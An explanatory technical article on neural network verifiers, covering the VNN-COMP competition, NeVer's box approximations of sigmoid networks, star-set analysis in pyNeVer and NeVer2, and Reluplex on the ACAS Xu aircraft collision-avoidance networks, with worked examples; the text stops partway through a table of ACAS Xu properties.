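# Neural network verifiers: what they prove, and which activation functions make proof tractable

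## What a neural network verifier is asked and what it answers

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network and a precisely stated property, and tries to determine whether the property holds for every input in a given region. When it succeeds, it returns either a proof or an input for which the network violates the property. Verifiers are part of formal verification, the field of computer science that proves statements about programs instead of testing them. Much of the interest in them comes from plans to use networks where a rare mistake could do serious harm, such as collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft. A trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, even though a person may be unable to read it. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that this makes formal proof possible in principle, much as it is for an ordinary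 program.

How well the principle works in practice depends on scale, and researchers have measured this every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) summarises the latest round, which thirteen tools entered.

### The network

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a stack of layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and applies a non-linear function to the sum. That function is the activation function. In symbols, layer i computes

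z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where z_0 is the input, W_i holds the layer's weights, b_i its biases, and σ is the activation function. Training sets the weights and biases. For a verifier they are constants.

Without activation functions the whole stack would collapse into a single weighted sum, and standard linear programming would answer the kind of question discussed here. The difficulty comes from the activation function, and three of them matter most in what follows:

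- ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which consists of two straight pieces: flat for negative z, rising for positive z.
- sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 with no straight piece anywhere.
- sign(z) = 1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise, which is flat except for one jump.

A network of ReLU neurons is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions and the network is a linear function within each one.

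A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2), for x between −1 and 1.

The property is that f(x) is at most 0.6.

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1/2) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1/2 | x | 0 | x |
| 1/2 to 1 | x | x − 1/2 | 1/2 |

The three rows cover every allowed x, and the largest value in the last column is 1/2, so the property holds. This is a complete proof, and it works by going through the on/off states of the two neurons one by one.

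### The property, and why solvers look for its opposite

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes the general question for a verifier as whether every input x in a set X produces an output f(x) in a set Y. Both sets are usually defined by linear inequalities. In the running example, X is the interval from −1 to 1, and Y is all numbers up to 0.6.

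A statement about every input is awkward to attack directly. Its opposite, "some input in X has an output outside Y", is a search problem, and solvers for search problems have existed for decades. One input settles the matter in one direction, and a demonstration that no such input exists settles it in the other. Verification tools therefore take the negated property as their question. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the query language that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) define in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the running example would look roughly like this, leaving out a first line with the version number:

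```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float64 [1])
  (declare-output Y float64 [1]))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.6))
```

The last line describes the failure. The network is in a separate file, so the tool works on the same model that an engineer would deploy. The type annotation `float64` is new in this version of the language. Computers run networks in rounded floating-point arithmetic, while solvers often treat them as using exact real numbers, and Roy and colleagues note that users of the older version could not specify which they meant.

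A verifier can come back with four outcomes:

- holds: no violating input exists, and the solver reports "UNSAT", short for unsatisfiable;
- violated: the solver reports "SAT" and returns a violating input, the counterexample;
- unknown: the method stopped without settling the question;
- timeout: the time limit ran out first.

The double negative confuses newcomers, because "UNSAT" means the property holds. If the limit in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.6, a solver might return x = 0.45, and anyone could confirm the violation by running the network once. There is no similarly quick way to check a "holds" answer.

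Unknown and timeout both leave the user without an answer, but they can have different causes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gave verifiers 900 seconds, and more than half of the inconclusive verdicts came close to that limit. Almost a third came within the first few seconds, which the paper interprets as tools rejecting instances outright. Some unknowns therefore have little to do with how hard the question is.

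### Why testing is not enough

Suppose one simply tried 201 evenly spaced inputs in the running example: −1, −0.99, and so on up to 1. Every one of them gives an output of at most 1/2. That leaves the points in between, and the gap is a real one. Add three ReLU neurons to the network, so that it computes

g(x) = f(x) + 50 · [ReLU(x − 0.701) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.705) + ReLU(x − 0.709)].

The bracket is zero everywhere except for a narrow tent between 0.701 and 0.709, so f and g agree on all 201 test points. But g(0.705) = 0.7, so g violates the property. A finer grid would detect this tent but miss a narrower one. Ruling out every such tent requires examining the weights, and a method that does this is already a verifier.

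The number of test points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so at 100 values per input, a network with five inputs needs ten billion. The ACAS Xu networks, 45 ReLU networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have five inputs each. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried out an early verifier on them in *Reluplex*. Earlier certification work on such systems had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues call insufficient for proving that the networks contain no faulty behaviour.

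### Sound and complete, and what each costs

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven is true. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time.

Definitions of completeness vary somewhat. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) counts a method as complete if it recognises every true property as true. Liu and colleagues also require every "violated" answer to be correct, because some methods overestimate the possible outputs and report a violation whenever the overestimate crosses the limit. Such an answer comes without a counterexample, so it is about as informative as "unknown".

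Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. The useful sound methods compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the neurons, layer by layer. According to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), this takes a fixed number of passes through the network, each requiring computation proportional to the number of weights. However, the bounds are loose, which can lead to what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the bounds are too loose to prove it. This can happen in the running example, because the simplest bound calculation gives only an upper bound of 1 on f.

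Complete verifiers can be slow. If a ReLU neuron's input can be negative or positive within the region, the verifier has to consider two cases, one with the neuron off and one with it on. Two such neurons give four combinations. (The table above has three rows because the fourth, with x below 0 and above 1/2, is impossible.) Three hundred such neurons, the size of one ACAS Xu network, give 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance.

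Verification is usually easier in practice than in the worst case. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) limited α,β-CROWN, currently the leading verifier, to 45 seconds of case-splitting per query. In the main robustness experiments, 1% of instances timed out on handwritten digits and 5% on TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft.

Results from the 2026 competition give a rough idea of how much splitting helps. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately simple baseline that searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to prove the property with bounds alone, without splitting. Ladner and colleagues report that it scored 1,007 violations and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds with splitting, scored 1,182 violations and 1,982 proofs. The baseline found about 85% as many counterexamples but only about 27% as many proofs. Splitting cannot explain the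 whole difference, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the organisers count it in 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN. Still, finding violations looks easier than proving properties, at least on these questions.

### Small neighbourhoods and large regions

Most published proofs concern local robustness. This property is defined for a single input x₀, such as a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and a size ε. The region X contains every input whose values each differ from the corresponding values in x₀ by at most ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout X. In one of the competition's image benchmarks, ε is 1/255, so each colour value can change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

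Local robustness is popular because it is easy to write as inequalities, whereas no one can write "the network recognises dogs" that way. Bollig remarks that someone who could would probably not need the network. A local robustness property requires only that the label does not change near a given picture, so a labelled dataset yields thousands of these properties automatically. Each one covers only a small neighbourhood around its picture.

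The other kind of property covers a large region that an engineer chose to represent a situation. One of the ten that Katz and colleagues wrote for the ACAS Xu networks concerns an intruder aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. The intruder flies almost exactly towards the drone at 960 feet per second or more, while the drone flies at 980 or more. The property is proved if "clear of conflict" is not the network's top-ranked advice for any input in this region.

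Writing such a property requires inputs that each mean something on their own, like a distance or a speed. Individual pixels don't, which is a large part of why these properties appear mostly in control problems. The competition's cersyve benchmark has the broadest of these properties, which must hold across the entire bounded state space of a control task with two to six dimensions.

### What a proof leaves open

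A verifier checks the property as written, which may not be the property the engineers want. Another of the ACAS Xu properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier correctly found that this property failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested. They later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

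Checking only that a network's label stays the same near an input can miss errors where the label should change. A network that labels every picture "cat" passes this check for every input, even though it is useless as a classifier.

A proof also covers only the inputs in its region. Adding ReLU(x − 1) to the running example changes nothing for x between −1 and 1, so the same proof still holds, but at x = 1.2 the output is 0.7. Regions used in practice can be very small. In MetaRoom, a benchmark on indoor robot vision, the verifier checks whether a classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre.

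### The competition as a yardstick

In VNN-COMP, an instance is a network, a property and a timeout. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its timeouts, such as 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks the machine type that suits its tool, with or without a graphics processor, and all the types cost the same. The regular track of 2026 had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks.

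A verifier scores 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", nothing for an "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. One wrong answer cancels the points from fifteen correct ones, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than about 94% of the time.

A wrong "holds" generally escapes the penalty, though, unless another tool finds the violation, because when tools disagree, the one claiming a violation must produce a valid counterexample. SobolBox, an entrant that works by sampling, reports "UNSAT" when its samples suggest that no violation is possible, and its own description calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers counted only two incorrect results against it in 2026. Nearly all of its 204 "UNSAT" answers may be right, but none of them is a proof.

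The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so the 12 cersyve instances count as much toward the overall score as the 1,080 in the largest benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, about 94% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the share of real questions verifiers can settle, because entrants vote on which benchmarks count and proposers adjust their difficulty. Some proposers made their benchmarks harder by removing images that a quick bound calculation already verifies, while the proposers of the vision-transformer benchmark cut their models down to two or three layers so that tools would have a chance of verifying them.

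## NeVer: sigmoid networks replaced by piecewise-linear approximations

The first automated verifier for neural networks, NeVer, was built for sigmoid networks. Pulina and Tacchella presented it in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally verified this kind of learned function before. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls the work seminal, but Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote that survey. An independent blog post, *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016), reports finding no earlier serious attempt with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a given logical combination of arithmetic constraints.

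NeVer handles networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and an output that is a plain weighted sum. The only property it checks is that the output stays between l and h for every input within given limits.

### Covering the curve with boxes

SMT solvers handle linear constraints well, and a ReLU consists of two linear cases. The sigmoid contains an exponential, so no finite number of linear cases reproduces it exactly. Pulina and Tacchella describe the theories for such functions as undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every formula in them. However, whether such an algorithm exists for the exponential alone is a long-standing open problem. Pulina and Tacchella therefore give the solver a coarser function that needs only linear constraints.

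NeVer divides the horizontal axis into steps of width p. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over any step. On the step that begins at z = kp, NeVer replaces the curve with a box that extends from σ(kp) to σ(kp) + p/4, and the neuron may output any value in that range. One long box covers each end of the curve, where the sigmoid is within p/4 of 0 or 1.

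To see the effect, replace the two ReLUs of the running example with sigmoids:

s(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1/2), for x between −1 and 1.

The true maximum is about 0.124, at x = 1/4. Let the property be that s(x) is at most 0.2, and start with p = 0.5. These are three of the boxes:

| Neuron input z | Allowed output |
|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.378 to 0.503 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.500 to 0.625 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.622 to 0.747 |

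For x between 0 and 0.5, the approximation lets the first neuron output as much as 0.625 and the second as little as 0.378, a difference of 0.247, which exceeds the limit of 0.2. But at x = 0.25 the real network outputs only 0.124. The counterexample is spurious, meaning it exists only in the approximation. With p = 0.25, the boxes are half as wide and half as tall, so the largest possible difference drops to 0.187, which proves the property.

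### The loop

NeVer automates this procedure:

1. Write the weights, the boxes, the input limits and the negated property as linear constraints, and pass them to the solver, which in the 2010 paper is HySAT.
2. If HySAT reports "UNSAT", stop. The property holds.
3. Otherwise HySAT returns a small region of inputs. Run the real network on the midpoint of that region. If the output is out of range, stop. The property is violated.
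4. If the output is in range, the counterexample is spurious. Divide p by a fixed number r greater than 1 and go back to step 1.

A "holds" answer means that none of the computations the solver checked breaks the property. These include every computation the real network can perform, because each real neuron's output lies inside the box for that step, whatever the input. The property therefore holds for the real network too.

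The refinement loop may never end. If the limit in the example were exactly the true maximum of s, the property would still hold, but every box extends slightly above the curve, so the approximation would exceed the limit for every p and refinement would continue forever. The loop may also fail to end when the property is violated, because NeVer tests only the midpoint of each region the solver returns, and those midpoints may keep falling just short of a violation. Pulina and Tacchella say only that they hope a reasonable number of refinements will be enough.

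Each refinement also makes the next query larger, because it narrows the boxes of every neuron along the whole curve. The counterexample triggers the refinement but plays no part in choosing where to refine. To measure the cost, Pulina and Tacchella took a property that NeVer could already prove at p = 0.5 and solved it again with narrower boxes:

| p | Variables | Clauses | HySAT time |
|---|---|---|---|
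| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 s |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 s |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

The answer was the same each time. The network behind this table had three hidden neurons. At p = 0.5 each neuron has about ten boxes, which allows up to a thousand combinations, while at p = 0.05 there are more than five million. A solver can discard most combinations without checking each one, but the timings suggest that this doesn't fully offset the growth in their number. It is therefore sensible to start with a coarse approximation and refine it when necessary.

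### The robot arm

Those three neurons belonged to a network that takes the six joint angles of a PUMA 500, an industrial robot arm, and predicts where the end of the arm will be along one axis. Pulina and Tacchella trained it on 141 examples from a simulator, all with the end of the arm between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, the range they considered safe. They wanted to prove that the predictions never leave that range.

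By the usual measures the network was good. When they repeatedly trained on 140 examples and tested on the one left out, the root-mean-square error was 2.4 cm and the largest error 12.3 cm. NeVer then checked several ranges, starting from p = 0.5 and dividing by 1.1 after each spurious counterexample:

| Range (metres) | Answer | Passes through the loop | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.35 | violated | 8 | 1.95 s |
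| ±0.45 | violated | 9 | 3.15 s |
| ±0.55 | violated | 12 | 6.87 s |
| ±0.575 | holds | 11 | 6.16 s |
| ±0.60 | holds | 1 | 0.79 s |
| ±0.65 | holds | 1 | 0.80 s |

A network with a typical error of 2.4 cm can predict a position more than 20 cm outside the range it was trained on. The best range NeVer could prove was 64% wider than the one its designers wanted, and they admit it would not satisfy anyone in practice. The two ranges closest to the network's real limits took the most work, as one would expect, because separating a near miss from a violation requires tight boxes.

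### Using spurious counterexamples for repair

A spurious counterexample is an input where the real network stays within the limit but a slightly less precise version of it would not. Pulina and Tacchella guessed that such inputs mark weak spots in the network, and the first one they examined supports this. While checking the range ±0.575, NeVer returned joint angles for which the network predicted 0.484 metres and the simulator gave 0.17. The error of 31 cm is about two and a half times the largest one in the leave-one-out tests.

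They added this input, with the simulator's answer, to the training data and trained a new network, for which NeVer proved a range of ±0.4. As a control, they trained ten other networks, each with one randomly chosen extra input instead. The best provable ranges for these were between ±0.47 and ±0.6. A second round reduced the range to ±0.355, compared with ±0.4 to ±0.56 for ten new controls.

Most applications have no simulator to provide the right answer, so the automatic version of the repair uses the network's own output as the label and retrains inside the loop. It reached ±0.45, which is 28% wider than the target instead of 64%.

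The automatic version relies on the network's own output, which may be wrong. Given the weak spot just described and the same ±0.575 range, it would have added 0.484 to the training data as the correct answer. The repair also isn't guaranteed to work. Pulina and Tacchella report that adding a single example sometimes made NeVer unable to confirm bounds it had proved before, and they have no theoretical explanation for why the method works. The evidence is encouraging but limited to one three-neuron network and twenty controls.

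### About twenty neurons

A year later, Pulina and Tacchella (2011) described the tool at greater length in *NeVer* and reported on more than one case study. The networks stayed small. Katz and colleagues, citing follow-up work from 2012, put the limit of the approach at 20 hidden neurons. With ten boxes per neuron, 20 neurons allow 10^20 combinations before any refinement.

The 2016 blog post criticised the property as well as the network's size, calling it "a bit boring" because it only requires the output to stay within a range. A range is arguably the right thing to check for Pulina and Tacchella's own examples of a robot arm, a chemical mixture and a drug dose. It's less useful for a classifier, whose answer depends on which of several outputs is largest.

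### Star sets

The Genoa group later changed both the representation and the networks they tested. *pyNeVer* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, 2021) presents a new tool that takes its basic technique from NNV, a verifier developed at Vanderbilt University. The tool pushes the set of all allowed inputs through the network layer by layer and checks whether the resulting outputs include a forbidden one, instead of handing the whole network to an SMT solver as the group's earlier tool did.

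To do this it needs a way of describing sets, and it uses star sets. A star set consists of a centre c, a matrix V and a list of linear constraints on some variables α:

{ c + Vα : Cα ≤ d }.

This description lets a verifier apply a layer's weighted sums exactly, using only matrix multiplications. If the layer computes Az + b, the new centre is Ac + b, the new matrix is AV, and the constraints stay the same.

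For each ReLU, pyNeVer solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest input the neuron can receive. If the input is never negative, the neuron outputs it unchanged, and if it is never positive, the neuron outputs zero. If the neuron is unstable, meaning its input can have either sign, pyNeVer can split the star into two, one for each case, which is exact. It can also keep a single star and enclose the ReLU in a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the function between the two bounds.

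The original running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2) with the limit 0.6, shows the difference:

- Splitting every unstable neuron (the "complete" analysis) produces three stars, one for each row of the table in the previous section. The largest output is 0.5, so the property holds.
- Using only triangles (the "over-approximate" analysis) keeps one star but adds a variable for each of the two neurons. The largest output comes out as 0.75, and the property remains unproved.
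- Splitting one neuron per layer and using triangles for the rest (the "mixed" analysis) picks the neuron with the largest triangle, here the first. This gives two stars and a largest output of 0.5, which is enough for a proof.

In the worst case, each unstable neuron doubles the number of stars in the complete analysis. Triangle relaxations avoid this doubling, but each one adds a variable to the later linear programs.

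Guidotti and colleagues tried all three analyses on nine properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. They chose these nine because the over-approximate analysis had failed on them, so its score of zero can't be used to estimate how often it fails in general. The complete analysis proved all nine, in 33 to 460 seconds each. The mixed analysis proved seven and never took longer than 31 seconds.

On the same questions, the complete analysis took about 24 minutes in total, compared with 13 for NNV and almost five hours for Marabou, an SMT-based successor to Reluplex. ERAN, which propagates bounds, performed best. Its complete version took about three minutes, and one of its incomplete, over-approximate versions proved eight of the nine.

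The group also tried counterexamples again, this time to decide where to refine. In *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi and Guidotti (2022) pick a point in the forbidden part of the over-approximated output and search for a real input whose output comes close to it. If that input doesn't violate the property, they estimate which neurons contributed most to its output and split those. They ran two versions ten times each on the same nine properties. One succeeded in 58 of 90 runs and the other in 55. The plain mixed analysis, which splits the same number of neurons, this time proved all nine properties.

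Their explanation seems mechanically plausible to me because the mixed analysis chooses a neuron in each layer after refining the earlier layers, so it can take into account how loose the bounds currently are. The counterexample method makes all its choices in advance.

### NeVer2 against other tools

NeVer2 puts a graphical interface on top of pyNeVer, so that engineers without a background in verification can design, train and check a network in one place. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2024), in *NeVer2*, compared it with NNV and α,β-CROWN on 499 questions, mostly about small control networks, with 15 minutes for each. The table gives the number of questions each tool settled, using NeVer2's complete analysis:

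| Benchmark | Neurons | Questions | NeVer2 | NNV | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 172 | 100 | 61 | 170 |
| Cruise control | 30–90 | 15 | 15 | – | – |
| Cartpole | 128 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 192 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Dubins Rejoin | 768 | 96 | 6 | 2 | 96 |
| Drone hovering | 48–448 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | | 499 | 332 | 271 | 482 |

NeVer2 did better than NNV, its closest relative, and clearly worse than α,β-CROWN. Star sets run into trouble on Dubins Rejoin because its network begins with a layer of 256 neurons, and the number of stars explodes almost immediately. The cruise-control row overstates NeVer2's advantage because the other two tools could not read the input regions, which are not simple boxes. Demarchi and colleagues believe that NNV's algorithm would have handled these regions if its parser had been able to read them.

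Part of the computation is solving linear programs, two for every neuron in every star. The current pyNeVer documentation calls this original algorithm SSLP ("Star-set with Linear Programming") and also lists SSBP ("Star-set with Bounds Propagation"), which NeVer2 used in the 2024 competition. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the tool first propagates symbolic bounds to identify unstable neurons. If the resulting outputs stay outside the forbidden region, the property holds. Otherwise, the tool looks for a real counterexample. If it finds none, it splits on an unstable neuron and repeats the process on both parts.

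Another verifier, NNV, still uses star sets. Ladner and colleagues list it among the 2026 entrants, with the same layer-by-layer method. Its developers have added a second method for larger networks, but it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### What happened to the sigmoid

Sources disagree about whether the current tools can verify sigmoid networks, which NeVer was built for. Guidotti and colleagues wrote in 2021 that pyNeVer had an abstraction for sigmoid neurons, but they tested only ReLU networks. pyNeVer's repository page lists verification for both ReLU and sigmoid, while the current documentation and the 2024 competition report list only ReLU. Demarchi and colleagues include sigmoid among the functions their code can propagate, but say in their conclusion that NeVer2 verifies only ReLU networks.

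Most likely, the sigmoid code is from an earlier version and the repository page is out of date on this point, even though someone updated its list of contributors after the 2024 competition. Sigmoid support is therefore not something users can count on.

The shift to ReLU suits the newer algorithm because splitting an unstable ReLU leaves two straight pieces, which removes the approximation error on that neuron. The analysis therefore becomes exact after finitely many splits. A sigmoid is still curved on both sides of a split, so each side still needs an approximation.

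## Reluplex and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks

An obvious way to verify a ReLU network is to write each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases and have an SMT solver check the combinations. Katz and colleagues found that in practice the number of combinations grew too quickly for this method to handle any but very small networks. Their algorithm, Reluplex, delays splitting a ReLU into its two cases for as long as it can. It worked on networks with 300 neurons when the limit was about 20.

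### The simplex method

The name Reluplex combines ReLU with simplex, a standard method for solving linear programs. Reluplex uses only the first phase of simplex, which looks for any solution rather than the best one. This phase takes a set of linear equations and a lower and upper bound for each variable. It either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist.

Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and sorts the variables into two groups. Each basic variable has an equation that expresses it in terms of the non-basic ones, and the non-basic variables can move freely. Two operations drive the search:

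- An update changes a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic ones, so the equations stay true.
- A pivot swaps the roles of a basic and a non-basic variable by solving the equation for the other one. All values stay the same.

At the start every variable is 0, which satisfies the equations but may not satisfy the bounds. Simplex then picks a variable outside its bounds. If the variable is non-basic, an update moves it back. If it is basic, simplex first pivots it with a variable that still has room to move in the right direction. If a repair pushes other variables out of bounds, simplex repairs those next.

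The search ends with "SAT" when every variable is within its bounds, and with "UNSAT" when some basic variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can be adjusted to bring it closer. For example, if s = x + y, x and y can each be at most 1, and s must be at least 3, then once x and y have both reached 1, s is 2 and cannot increase, so there is no solution.

### A ReLU as two variables that may disagree

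Simplex handles only linear equations, and a ReLU is not linear. Reluplex therefore gives each ReLU neuron two variables, one for its input (a weighted sum) and one for its output. Linear equations connect these variables to the neighbouring layers. Reluplex keeps a separate list of the pairs in which the output should equal max(0, input). During the search it allows pairs to violate this rule, much as simplex allows variables to be out of bounds.

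The search repeats these steps:

1. Repair all variables that are out of bounds, using simplex.
2. If some pair disagrees, change one of its two variables to match the other, with a pivot first if necessary. Then return to step 1.
3. If the same pair has needed five repairs, split on it. One branch assumes that the input is at least 0, so the output equals the input. The other assumes that the input is at most 0, so the output is 0.

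Katz and colleagues chose the number five by experiment. If all bounds hold and all pairs agree, the values describe a real computation of the network, and the answer is "SAT". If every branch ends in a contradiction, the answer is "UNSAT".

The limit on repairs also guarantees that the search ends. In the worst case, Reluplex splits on every ReLU, leaving only linear problems, which simplex can always solve. Reluplex is therefore sound and complete in exact arithmetic, although the implementation uses rounded floating-point numbers for speed.

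### A query solved without a split

Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The output is the absolute value of x. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The answer is yes, because the output equals x on that interval. The example illustrates how Reluplex reaches that answer.

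Let p and P be the input and output of the first neuron, and q and Q those of the second. The network then amounts to three equations: p = x, q = −x and y = P + Q. Reluplex adds one extra variable for each,

a₁ = p − x, a₂ = q + x, a₃ = y − P − Q,

and sets both bounds of each extra variable to 0. The extra variables are the basic ones at the start.

| Step | x | p | P | q | Q | y | Remaining problem |
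|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₃ with P, reset a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p and P disagree |
| Set p to match P | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₁ with x, reset a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₂ with q, reset a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

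Reluplex returned "SAT", with x = 0.5, after repairing one ReLU pair and making no splits. The second pair needed no repair, since ReLU(−0.5) is 0.

### Tightening bounds

A satisfiable query like this one needs only one good set of values. To prove a property, Reluplex has to rule out all of them, and for that it relies heavily on deriving tighter bounds as it goes. If a basic variable equals a weighted sum of other variables, its value can't be lower than

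(sum of c·l over the positive weights c) + (sum of c·u over the negative weights c),

where l and u are the lower and upper bounds of the variable that c multiplies. The upper bound works the same way with l and u exchanged. When the new bounds show that a ReLU's input or output must be positive, the ReLU is active in every remaining solution, and Reluplex no longer has to consider the other case. An input that must be negative likewise fixes the ReLU as inactive.

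The report's running example shows how far this can go. The network is f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2), and the property is that the output never exceeds 0.6. Write U and W for the outputs of the two neurons, so that y = U − W, and look for a solution with y at least 0.6:

1. Since U = y + W and W is never negative, U is at least 0.6.
2. The first ReLU is therefore active, which means U = x, so x is at least 0.6.
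3. The input of the second ReLU, x − 1/2, is then at least 0.1, so this ReLU is active too and W = x − 1/2.
4. Hence y = x − (x − 1/2) = 1/2, which contradicts the requirement that y be at least 0.6.

The property holds, and the proof needed no split. The star-set analysis with triangles alone could not prove it, because that analysis computes forwards from the input and checks the property only at the end. Here the negated property is a constraint from the start, and its consequences propagate backwards through the network.

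Tightening takes time, so Reluplex applies it to one variable after each pivot and to all equations only once every few thousand pivots. Katz and colleagues judged it well worth the time. On the aircraft networks, they found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for tightening to settle all the others.

When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current branch has no solution and Reluplex has to undo a split. The most recent split may have nothing to do with the contradiction. Suppose Reluplex has made eight nested splits and the conflicting bounds follow from the fifth. It can then discard splits six through eight at once, instead of exploring their other branches and reaching the same contradiction again. This technique, called conflict analysis, comes from SAT and SMT solvers.

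### Comparison with general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. They tested the solvers on two of the aircraft networks, using eight simple queries about whether a given output could reach a given value. Each solver had four hours per query.

| Solver | Queries solved (of 8) | Time per solved query |
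|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 s |
| MathSAT | 2 | 34 and 163 min |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 s each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 s |

Gurobi's logs show that it was fast whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out otherwise. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor performance to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic.

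The comparison has some limits. All eight queries were satisfiable, so it measures how well the solvers find inputs and says nothing about proofs. The encoding also put Gurobi at a disadvantage. For a ReLU with input x and output y, it used two on/off variables that add up to 1 and a very large constant M:

y ≥ 0, −M·b_off ≤ x − y ≤ M·b_off, x ≤ M·b_on, y ≤ M·b_on.

With b_on = 1 this forces y = x, and with b_off = 1 it forces y = 0. But mixed-integer solvers begin by letting the on/off variables take fractional values. If both are 1/2 and M is huge, x and y can be almost anything, so the starting problem contains hardly any information about the ReLU. Calculating a small M for each neuron from its bounds would have helped. Today, α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer formulation on smaller networks and combines it with tight bounds for these neurons.

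### What the ACAS Xu networks do

Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which engineers developed after midair collisions. ACAS X is a newer system. Its variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, gives only horizontal advice, meaning whether to turn and how sharply.

Development of ACAS Xu had focused on a lookup table that lists the advice for each combination of sensor measurements. The table takes more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained neural networks to replace it. Together, the 45 networks need less than 3 MB, and because their output varies continuously with the input, they can sometimes do better than the table.

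The advice depends on seven quantities:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's
- the speed of the drone
- the speed of the intruder
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advice

The engineers trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of the last two inputs, using nine time values between 0 and 100 seconds and the five possible pieces of advice. Each network takes only the other five inputs, and lookups are faster than with a single large network. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total and, according to Ladner and colleagues, about 13,000 parameters.

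The network outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", a weak left turn, a weak right turn, a strong left turn and a strong right turn. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, a strong one by 3. The option with the lowest score is the network's advice.

### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The times and split counts below are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer. "Clear" means "clear of conflict".

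| | Property | Networks | Result | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | 45 | holds on 41, timeout on 4 | 110 h | 1,522,384 |
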